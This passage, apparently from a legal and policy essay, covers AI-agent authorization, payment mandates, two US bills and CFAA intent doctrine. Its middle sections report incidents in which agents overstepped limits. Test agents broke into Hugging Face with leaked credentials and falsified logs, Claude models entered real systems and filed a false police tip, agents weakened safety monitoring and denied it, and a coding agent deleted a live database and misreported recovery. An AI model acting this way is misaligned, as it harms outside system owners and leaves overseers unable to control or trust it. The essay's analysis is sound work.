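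Narrower scopes help only a little. A bank could offer "transfer up to $500", but it can't prepare a scope for every combination of amount and recipient, and some instructions, such as choosing "the cheapest tariff", depend on facts the assistant has to look up first. A newer OAuth extension lets a token carry exact details, but then the user has to approve each request separately. Of the 100 ordinary tasks in Sharma and colleagues' tests, 44 needed at least three requests and 26 at least five. People who face that many prompts tend to switch on automatic approval.

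One proposal treats the user's instruction as the authorization. Each server uses a language model to turn the instruction into a formal description of the request it should receive, then checks the actual request against that description. When a value comes from another company's server, such as a bank balance, that server signs it so the agent can't alter it. Requests that don't match go to the user for approval. In tests, the system accepted all 100 ordinary tasks and blocked all 634 hostile requests.

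With the instruction "move me to the cheapest tariff", this would catch the gas cancellation, because the supplier's description would not mention gas. However, the design depends on an unambiguous instruction, and "sort out my energy bills" is ambiguous. It also relies on the supplier to interpret a message from a customer who is trying to pay it less. If the supplier's model interprets her instruction too narrowly, she gets an extra confirmation prompt, and a supplier that wanted to keep customers on expensive tariffs might be slow to fix that. The supplier would also see the whole instruction, so if she had written "switch me to anything under $90 a month", it would learn the most she was willing to pay.

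South and colleagues trust language less. They would have a model translate the user's wishes into fixed rules about which files, accounts or tools the agent may use, and she would review those rules before the agent starts. Even if someone tricks the agent, it can't bypass them. Sharma and colleagues answer that fixed rules can't express a task. Each group is right about part of the electricity example. A rule that blocks access to the gas contract prevents the assistant from cancelling it, even if the assistant badly misreads her request. But that rule doesn't stop the assistant from signing a two-year electricity contract with an exit fee, because the assistant must use the page where that contract appears.

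### Signed purchase mandates

Payment companies have gone furthest toward recording what the customer wanted, perhaps because they already handle disputes over who approved a charge. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed records called mandates. According to the specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying, a payment mandate covers how it pays, and either can serve as evidence in a dispute.

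Each mandate starts out open and later closes, according to Nishant Kaushik of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in. An open mandate might say that the customer wants a kettle for no more than $40 and will pay with a particular card. The closed mandate records the exact kettle and price. If the customer is present, she can approve the final purchase. If she isn't, the agent can authorize it within the limits she set, and the record shows both her limits and the agent's choice. That is enough to settle a complaint that the kettle cost $70, but not a complaint that the agent chose a bad $39 kettle. The record also doesn't cover acts that aren't purchases, such as canceling a gas contract.

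OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released a different standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in September 2025. It lets an assistant place an order through a shop's own checkout system, using a payment token that works only for that shop and up to a set amount. The token limits what a mistaken or hijacked agent can spend, but it records less about what the customer wanted than an open mandate does.

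Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026, as PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reported. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's payments group. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a group on how agents prove their authority, and one of its vice-chairs is from Amazon. In July, Lumar's *AP2* described the protocol as being in "early pilots". Lumar, which analyzes websites, added that neither AP2 nor the OpenAI and Stripe protocol leaves anything on a site for a crawler to count, so outsiders can't easily measure how many shops use them.

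### The AI AGENT Act

All of these systems are voluntary, so a website that wants no outside agents can ignore them. In June 2026, the office of Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a discussion draft of a bill, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, that would take that choice away from the largest platforms. It would give users a right to appoint "custodial user agents" to manage their purchases, posts and account settings on platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. Those platforms would have to maintain an interface for agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. Amazon would presumably qualify. The electricity customer would gain nothing, because no American electricity supplier has close to that many customers.

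In return, providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could remove them for violations. Independent bodies could certify agents, and a certified agent would be presumed to comply. The draft directs the FTC to make sure that each request on a user's behalf is "verifiable" and that users can easily revoke permission. It also directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to find or develop standards for limited, revocable credentials and for records of what agents do. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reported that providers would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity, which is more specific than the draft's wording.

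The agent's duties resemble those in agency law. It must not act in a way "inconsistent with the directions or reasonable expectations of the user", and it may not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific consent. Providers can't escape these duties through their terms of service. On a covered platform, an unwanted cancellation would therefore be a breach of duty to the user, which seems a better description than hacking. But the draft puts the duties on the software, which can't be sued. It attributes violations to the provider only when they form "a pattern or practice", though another clause lets the FTC deregister a provider whose agent has violated the duties. A customer with one canceled contract might therefore have no remedy under the draft.

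A platform could still refuse an agent if its provider had not registered, if it repeatedly facilitated fraud, or if the user had withdrawn consent. It could also set security standards and turn away agents that failed them. It would have to report each such refusal to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider could also appeal. These rules address the worry that identification makes it easier to exclude rivals, but they leave some room for pretexts because the agent would stay out until its provider showed that it met the standards or won an appeal. To win, the provider would have to show that the refusal was arbitrary or that the platform's own submission did not support it.

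The draft never mentions the CFAA, but it preserves every "privacy or security provision of Federal law", which appears to include the CFAA. An agent that used the official interface would face little legal risk, because the platform would be required by law to admit it. The draft would not improve the position of an agent working in the user's browser. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine observed that the bill gives agents a separate "door" and doesn't address those that interact with a platform as the user. The bill therefore leaves out the arrangement at issue in *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

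Warner introduced the bill, S. 5051, on July 21, 2026. The U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* lists no other sponsor and shows its referral to the Commerce Committee. Davis Wright Tremaine's main criticism is that the bill doesn't specify when an agent can bind its user, or who pays when an authenticated agent misreads an instruction or follows a planted instruction. The June draft would have a group of federal agencies propose ways to prevent harm to businesses and the government from fraud, misuse and "genuine mistake", but that list doesn't include consumers' losses. A separate proposal, the AI Agent Accountability Act, addresses liability.

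Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that the technology is ready. A log can show what an agent did, but agents can't yet reliably explain why they did it. Without that explanation, it may be difficult to tell whether an agent honestly misread the user's wishes or chose to favor the provider. Goodman doesn't regard this as fatal, because she thinks Congress can push auditing methods forward. She also warns that the FTC, which would decide which agents may register, has become less independent since the Supreme Court allowed presidents to fire its commissioners. The European Union already requires some large platforms to open up to competitors' products, and it has had difficulty enforcing that against Meta and Apple.

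### The Stop Rogue AI Act

In September 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to help organizations know which agents are on their own networks. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, NIST would write standards for keeping a continuous inventory of agents, verifying who built and operates each one, monitoring what they do, and revoking their access at any time. Federal agencies and their contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents.

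Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reported that NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would be voluntary for most organizations. It also reported that AI bills had made little progress in Congress that session. The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox, which sell network security or internet naming services and could gain business from it.

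Unlike Warner's bill, this one gives agents no right of access. It would be most useful to the electricity supplier in Case 4, where the assistant uses a staff password to reach the billing system. A supplier that kept an inventory of its agents might notice one it didn't recognize, and the tamper-proof logs that the standards would cover could show which password the assistant used and what it opened. The supplier could then cut off access quickly and prove what happened, but it would still have to show that somebody intended the assistant to enter the system.

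## Recorded cases of agents going beyond their instructions

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found other people's login credentials online and used them to break into Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models. The incident is similar to the hypothetical one in Case 4, which involves a staff password.

Most of the serious cases on record arose while AI companies were testing their models or using them internally. The company set the task, so it acted as both user and provider, and these cases can't show how responsibility should be divided between a customer and a provider. The companies had also often turned off safeguards that customers' agents run with. Most of the accounts come from the companies themselves, which decide what to look for and what to publish.

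### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software. Each agent had to attack one assigned program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the instructions said that an agent would fail if it used any other approach. OpenAI meant the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

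The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible because the program can't be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents stuck on such tasks began leaving messages for each other on a shared internal service, reached the internet and looked for ways to cheat. One agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face users' credentials on a public page and posted them for the others.

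Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to a technical report from OpenAI. They also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and stored material in an account held by another company's customer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that the agents had compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face. None of the system owners or account holders had given permission, and OpenAI's instructions didn't cover any of these actions, so this is Case 4.

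Some models recognized the problem in the reasoning they wrote as they worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent as writing "This is arguably unauthorized" before deciding that the goal still mattered. Another first objected to harming real infrastructure, then treated a fellow agent's "GO" message as authorization and went ahead. Under agency law, that message would not grant authority, because authority has to come from the principal. Some agents refused to take part.

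The agents gained nothing by the intrusion. Most had already obtained their flags by cheating, but they expected an automated grader to check how they got them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about that grader. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents got their flags.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, Hugging Face said that its own AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intruder and that it had notified law enforcement, but that it didn't yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. It linked the intrusion to its own agents on July 20, after an alert about unusual activity in its systems.

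OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On June 27, staff traced another alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported OpenAI's finding that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behavior. These facts are relevant to what the company knew and how careful it was, which the standards in the next two sections treat differently.

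The known harm was moderate. The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models it hosts. But it had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, which are the kinds of costs the CFAA counts as loss.

### Why the numbers differ

The published figures for this incident seem to conflict, mostly because they measure different things. Wijk and colleagues counted agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands, about 1,200 of them used the main message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between July 8 and July 13. Hugging Face counted the intruder's actions, first reporting more than 17,000 and later about 17,600. OpenAI's technical report gives figures for what the agents reached, such as the 41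 servers.

Hugging Face's figure of 17,600 actions is a minimum. Its later timeline, which skybrian quotes, covers only the actions that the company was "able to recover". Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reprints the company's explanation that it retrieved "some of the agent logs" from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. The total would average about 25 actions for each of the 700 agents, which is very few given that their records often ran to millions of words or word fragments, although much of that activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face.

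Accounts of how long the incident lasted differ for a similar reason. The recovered actions span about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected its wording on this point. Reports that put all 17,600 actions into two and a half days confuse the two periods.

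The independent investigation also has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact what they published, and they used AI to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. In about 7 percent of those transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record to show a different command from the one they ran. All the falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious tests. Still, a court that wants to know what an agent did would be safer relying on records kept by the system owner, such as the token and signature records described earlier, than on the agent's own log.

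### Agents told they had no internet access

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude entered the systems of three real organizations in six of 141,006 test runs. Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where to look. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the tests.

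The most serious incident involved a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 entered the real company's systems, extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. It eventually recognized each time that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason.

In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third incident, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

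These incidents are harder to classify than the Hugging Face one. No owner had given permission, but Anthropic's prompt could be read as asking for the attacks. If an agent's instructions cover whatever a reasonable person would take them to cover, they could include attacking anything within reach when the agent has been told that all of it is simulated. That would be Case 2, in which the user's instruction covers the act and the owner forbids it. It becomes Case 4 once the agent has good evidence that the target is real. Opus 4.7 moved into Case 4 when it recognized a real company and carried on.

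Mythos 5 is a harder case to classify. It wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' calendars showed 2026. Anthropic thought that a human participant who had to go to the same lengths, including trying to pay for a phone number, would probably have realized that this was not an exercise. By a reasonable person's standard, this is therefore also Case 4, despite the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation.

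In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. That explanation doesn't fit a later case, in which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute was in the position of the user, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off.

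Two of the three organizations in Anthropic's July report had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Owners can't complain about intrusions they don't know about, so the public record probably understates how often they happen. Anthropic's first search also missed some relevant transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and described a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts that found nothing else as serious.

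Anthropic has since built a tool that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a further check of recent tests, which found that models had made use of several misconfigured test environments without compromising any outside system.

### Government websites

OpenAI later published more cases, 19 by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June. In one, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, in June. Information Age reported that the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The incident led to proposals to change Australian law.

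ABC News reported two other OpenAI cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents falsely denied having done so. The agents misjudged what their instructions allowed, but they did not need an outside owner's permission because OpenAI controlled the systems as well as the agents.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers milder behavior, some of it on US federal, state and local government websites. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, and it worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Both are Case 4, because nobody had asked for these steps and the owners had put up a barrier. Claude also got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Whoever set up the agent chose those limits, so bypassing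 them doesn't show whether the website's owner objects. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and said it had notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

The best-known case in that report involved a police tip form, not a break-in. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came across a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

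The police form was open to the public, so the department permitted access to it, though it didn't permit false reports. Anthropic hadn't expressly forbidden the submission, but it falls under Case 3 because no reasonable person asked to try out web pages would think the job included inventing evidence about a murder.

Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reported that the site's filter marked the tip as spam before it reached detectives. The department still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", because such "cases involve real victims, grieving families", as the headline of Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) put it. Access law offers the department very little recourse, since the model bypassed no access barrier and the cost of one piece of spam is tiny. Anthropic turned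 off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring detects such behavior.

### Agents working for ordinary users

The clearest example of Case 3 involving a customer dates from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He said that the agent deleted his live database after he had told it to make no more changes, then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologized. The agent had the permissions it needed to alter the database, so it violated only Lemkin's instructions.

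Perplexity's shopping assistant remains the main example of Case 2.

| | Does the system owner permit it? | Does the user's instruction cover it? | Recorded examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Yes | Yes | Ordinary use |
| Case 2 | No | Yes | Perplexity's assistant on Amazon; Claude in real companies' systems while it had reason to think them simulated |
| Case 3 | Yes | No | The false tip in Philadelphia; the deletion of Lemkin's database |
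| Case 4 | No | No | Hugging Face; the Medicare portal; data behind a fee or token; Opus 4.7 after it recognized a real company |

The most serious examples, in Case 4, don't necessarily show what customers should expect. Laboratories were looking for intrusions, and many of the tests asked the models to break into things. An assistant doing an ordinary task has less reason to break in, and it usually runs with more safeguards. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the public ChatGPT product's software and standing instructions.

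That result provides little evidence about Case 3, where the agent misreads what its user wants but does not break into any system. Such mistakes are also less likely to become known, because a customer whose assistant cancels her gas contract may just phone her supplier to have it restored.

### How often agents exceed a limit

The existing measurements count different things under different conditions. The last two rows come from Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, as summarized by hugobowne in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*.

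| Setting | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5, internet on | Runs in which the model exceeded the scope and affected outsiders | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| Anthropic's first search of its security tests | Runs in which Claude entered a real organization's systems | 6 of 141,006 |
| OpenAI's agents on the message board for at least four hours before the attack | Agents that joined the attack | Over 90% of 533 |
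| Anthropic's automated monitoring of Mythos Preview | Responses that got around a restriction | Under 0.01% |
| Anthropic's coding tests with prewritten openings | Destructive behavior | 18–25% for Mythos Preview; 40–48% for Opus 4.6 |

A low average rate of overstepping can hide situations in which it is the normal result. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were at most a few percent of those OpenAI launched, but well over half of those that used the message board. Agents that had spent hours among others already cheating joined in almost automatically.

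The share of tasks affected could be much higher than the monitoring figure, which counts responses, because an agent may produce a hundred responses in one task. If one response in 10,000 got around a restriction, and each fell in a different task, about one task in a hundred would be affected. The true rate could be much lower, because Anthropic gave only an upper limit and violations may cluster in a few tasks. The figure also leaves out any violations the monitor failed to detect.

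The coding tests are the closest to what happened to Lemkin because they concern damage done during ordinary work. But the evaluators wrote the beginning of the model's response, so the tests measure how readily a model continues bad behavior rather than how often it starts. The drop from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview suggests that training can reduce such behavior considerably. None of these measurements gives the figure that would be useful to the electricity customer, which is the share of everyday errands in which an agent does something its user didn't ask for.

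## Standards that look at intent

The CFAA punishes only people who access a computer intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI told its agents to enter Hugging Face. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. Lawyers have proposed several ways to find intent behind an agent's act. Most of these proposals work well against people who use agents to commit crimes, but badly when an agent breaks in without being told to.

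### What a person has to intend

In 1986 Congress replaced the 1984 statute's "knowingly" with "intentionally" in § 1030(a)(2). The Second Circuit traced the history of this change in *United States v. Morris* (1991), the leading case on what an intruder has to intend. The Senate Judiciary Committee worried that "knowingly" might catch someone who stumbled into another person's file by accident, especially if he was allowed to use the computer. Congress wanted to concentrate on people who showed "a clear intent to enter, without proper authorization".

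On this view, an intruder must intend to enter the computer and know that he lacks permission. Kerr noted in *Cybercrime's Scope* that most computer misuse statutes require both, and that defendants had disputed their state of mind only when the statute also required damage. People who break into computers nearly always know they are doing it, so courts had little reason to work out the details of these requirements.

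The recent incidents provide that reason. OpenAI's staff did not intend their agents to enter any outside company's computers. Anthropic's staff did ask for a break-in, but they did not know they lacked any permission they needed.

A court examines what the party that accessed the computer knew and intended. When a customer uses an AI assistant to shop, that party is usually the customer, at least under the Ninth Circuit's *Perplexity* ruling. When a company runs agents for its own purposes, that party is the company, which can know or intend things only through its employees.

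### How prosecutors apply the standard

Federal prosecutors follow *9-48.000*, a section of the Justice Department's manual last updated in May 2022. They must consult the department's computer crime specialists before bringing a CFAA charge. They may charge someone with access without authorization only if nobody entitled to give permission had given it under any circumstances, the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, and a prosecution would serve the department's goals for privacy and security. To charge someone with exceeding authorized access, they must also show that code or configuration, rather than a contract, divided the computer into areas, and that the defendant entered an area that was completely closed to him.

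Knowing the facts is different from knowing the law. A provider that has read a supplier's letter telling it to stay out knows the relevant fact, even if its lawyers have told it the letter has no legal effect.

Prosecutors can prove this knowledge with evidence of technology meant to keep people out (even if it failed), a written or spoken warning, or the defendant's own statements. AI agents produce many such statements. If an AI agent could be a defendant, the one that wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and carried on would have given prosecutors most of the proof they needed.

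The policy also covers much of Case 2, where the electricity supplier forbids AI agents and the customer uses one anyway. Prosecutors will not claim that someone exceeded authorized access solely by breaking the terms of a web service open to the public. But once that person has received and understood an unambiguous written demand from the owner to stop, prosecutors treat the permission as withdrawn, which is close to the rule in *Power Ventures*.

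Prosecutors should also decline cases of good-faith security research, which means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. This exception probably wouldn't apply to OpenAI's testing, because OpenAI was studying its own models, and the agents entered Hugging Face to find out about a grader, which did nothing for Hugging Face's security.

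The Justice Department's policy binds only prosecutors. It gives defendants no rights, and a company such as Amazon can sue over conduct that the department would not prosecute.

President Trump gave these cases a higher priority in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, 2026. Section 4 of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA and the identity fraud and wire fraud statutes against people who use AI to "illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The order doesn't change the elements of the offense, and a president cannot amend a criminal statute by order. It covers only access that is already illegal and requires officials to act consistently with existing law.

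In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) warn that the order could allow companies testing agents with reduced safeguards to be prosecuted or sued where they previously could not. This overstates the order's effect. The order may make prosecutors more likely to examine a case, but it does not change the rules that decide a civil suit.

It isn't clear that investigators are examining the AI companies. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reported in late September that the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation. FBI director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing that the bureau needed to pursue people who created models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". The companies' disclosures describe no such intent.

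### The Morris worm

In the fall of 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell, wrote a "worm", a program that would copy itself from one machine to the next across the internet. He wanted to show how poor the security of computer networks was. The worm could get into a machine in four ways. It could exploit a bug in a program that handled email, or another in a program that gave out limited information about a computer's users. It could also use a feature that let some people move between machines without a password, or it could guess passwords.

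Morris did not want to crash anything. Several copies of the worm would slow a machine down and reveal the infection, so the worm first checked whether the machine already had a copy. Because a programmer could have kept the worm out by making the machine always report a copy, Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that response. He badly underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machine.

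Morris released the worm on November 2 from a computer at MIT, to hide that it came from Cornell, and soon found that it was spreading much faster than he had expected. He and a friend at Harvard sent out anonymous instructions for killing it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centers. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. A jury convicted Morris under the CFAA, and he received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

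The provision Morris had violated, which Congress has since rewritten, covered anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization, damaged information or prevented its authorized use, and thereby caused at least $1,000 in losses. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the harm as well as to the access, so the government had to prove that he meant to stop people from using their computers. His reading had some support in the legislative history, where a House report called the offense "malicious damage" and a Senate report described it as aimed at people who intentionally alter or destroy data.

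The court rejected the argument because Congress had changed the statute's wording. The 1984 version put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, while the 1986 version put "intentionally" before the access only. The court concluded that the intent requirement applies only to access, so a person who intentionally breaks in is liable even for damage he did not intend. Congress later split the offense into three, one of which, § 1030(a)(5)(C), still covers an intruder who causes damage and loss by accident.

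Morris also claimed that he had only exceeded authorized access, which this provision did not punish. He was allowed to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and to send email to other machines and look up their users from there. The court answered that he had not used the email and user-lookup programs "in any way related to their intended function". Instead of sending email or looking up users, he had found holes that gave him a "special and unauthorized access route" into other computers. The worm was also designed to guess passwords to get into machines where he had no account.

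This "intended function" reasoning is useful for agents because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. An assistant that ends a gas contract on the cancellation page is using the page for its purpose, but one that logs in with a staff password is misusing a login that exists to admit staff. Applied too broadly, though, the reasoning would turn any odd use of a website into hacking. The Philadelphia police put up their tip form to collect real tips, and Claude used it to submit an invented one. This didn't give Claude access to anything closed to it, whereas the holes Morris found let him into computers that were closed to him. The reasoning seems sound only for misuse that gives this kind of access, which is also the reading that fits best with *Van Buren*.

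### When nobody chose the target

Cohen and colleagues think *Morris* supports a case against the AI companies, because Morris's worm spread and did damage "without further direction from its creator". According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), some people have asked why the companies' position differs from his. Morris didn't choose individual targets either, and releasing the worm without knowing which machines it would reach did not help his defense.

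But Morris knew what kind of computers his worm would enter, because he wrote it to get into ones where he had no account, and it did. His mistake was about how often it would copy itself. OpenAI made a more basic mistake when it told its agents to attack assigned programs on a network it thought was closed, and they attacked somebody else's servers. Morris would have been in the same position if he had written the worm for an isolated laboratory network and it had escaped through a faulty connection. He would have had a good defense under the court's reasoning, since Congress chose the word "intentionally" to exclude inadvertent access.

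A general intention can be enough to meet an intent standard. Someone who tells an agent to get a company's customer list "from wherever you can" hasn't named a computer, but he means the agent to enter closed ones if that is where the list is. *Morris* suggests that this is enough. An instruction to find the cheapest tariff, however, doesn't describe an intrusion. A person who sets a goal does not intend every possible method of reaching it, and Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, observes that a rogue agent may "simply pursue its assigned goal using methods that exceed its authorized scope".

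OpenAI's instructions had ruled out every approach except the assigned one. Techdirt suggests instead that the agents in these incidents were following their makers' request to achieve a goal "by any means necessary". If that were true, OpenAI would be much closer to Morris.

In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars, N.A., Inc.* (2021), the defendant's access was deliberate and only the damage was accidental. Kent Bowen sued on behalf of car owners, alleging that a software update in May 2020 had made the entertainment and navigation units in thousands of cars, including his 2011 Panamera, reboot repeatedly. A federal trial court in Georgia refused to dismiss the case. According to Cohen and colleagues, the court found that Bowen had adequately alleged intent even though nobody had wanted the damage. Seyfarth, a law firm, thought this was the first time a court had considered how the CFAA applies to computers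 installed in vehicles.

The ruling is weak authority. At that stage a court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, and Seyfarth later reported a proposed settlement, so no jury weighed the evidence of intent. The case is also less like the Hugging Face incident than *Morris* is, because an update goes to the cars it is meant for. Among the electricity cases, it is most like Case 3, in which an assistant enters a customer's account as planned and cancels her gas by mistake. The comparison is imperfect, since the customer had asked the assistant to enter her account.

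### Looking for someone who knew

The user's purpose settles the easy cases. If a criminal sends an agent to steal passwords, he intends the theft even if the agent works out the steps by itself. An ordinary customer intends her assistant to use only her own account, but her intent can change while it works. Suppose the assistant finds a staff password and asks whether to use it. If she reads the message and agrees, she now intends access beyond her own account. If she approves without reading, she has been careless, and Congress did not mean the law to cover carelessness.

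Providers face a different argument, that they now know what their agents can do. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on privacy and AI, who thinks only the first organization to have such an incident could plead ignorance. After "a second or third or fourth", Kajunju argues, another intrusion is at least knowing.

The argument doesn't cover most of the intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic have described, because they took place before OpenAI made the problem public in July 2026. It also conflicts with the wording of the statute, since Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in § 1030(a)(2). Criminal lawyers usually say that a person intends a result if he wants it or is practically certain that it will follow. Knowing that it might follow is not enough. Carmakers, for example, know that people will die in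 their cars, but they don't intend those deaths.

How certain a company is that its agents will overstep depends on what it repeats. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs. If every run carries that same independent risk, the chance of completing another 43 unchanged runs without an incident is about one in 24,000. Not all nine incidents were necessarily break-ins. But if a laboratory's agents broke into other people's systems at that rate and it simply started the test again, it could hardly claim that it hadn't intended the result.

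The same arithmetic leads to strange results for consumer products. Suppose a provider's agents enter a forbidden system once in a million tasks, and the provider runs ten million tasks a day. The provider can be practically certain that several intrusions will happen every day. Yet it would be odd to call it a deliberate hacker, and odder still if that label depended on how many customers it had. The two examples differ mainly in how many runs must be counted together before an intrusion becomes certain, and the CFAA gives no guidance on that. Kajunju's argument is more convincing as evidence of carelessness than of intent.

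Under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Supreme Court patent case, a defendant is willfully blind if he believes it highly probable that a fact exists and deliberately avoids learning of it. Courts then treat him as if he knew. A provider would meet both conditions if it expected letters from website owners and told its staff not to open them, or if it deleted its agents' logs because it suspected they recorded break-ins.

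A provider that merely fails to look for intrusions is not willfully blind to them. Anthropic searched its old test records only after OpenAI's disclosure, but nothing suggests that it had suspected the intrusions and avoided finding them. Willful blindness also establishes only knowledge, so it can show that a provider knew an owner objected, but not that the provider intended its agent to enter the owner's system.

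Intent standards give companies a reason not to monitor their agents closely. A company that does is more likely to have an employee who sees an intrusion under way. If that employee lets it continue, a prosecutor can point to a person who knew about the access and allowed it. A company that never installed monitoring has no such employee, and willful blindness applies only if it went without monitoring in order not to know.

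In a large company, the relevant knowledge may also be scattered. One employee may know that the agents have reached the internet, while another knows that they are searching for passwords. Some courts have combined such pieces and treated the company as knowing all of them, notably in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), about a bank that had failed to report large cash withdrawals. Intentions are harder to combine. An article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' work, cites an appeals court ruling involving the tobacco company Philip Morris, under which a corporation's guilt "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees".

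OpenAI's internal warnings in May and June, taken together, might establish that the company knew some of its agents were getting out. But as the blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out, nobody at OpenAI knew that Hugging Face was involved until the intrusion was over. Even the employees' combined knowledge therefore doesn't amount to an intention to enter Hugging Face's servers.

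### Can an agent have the intent?

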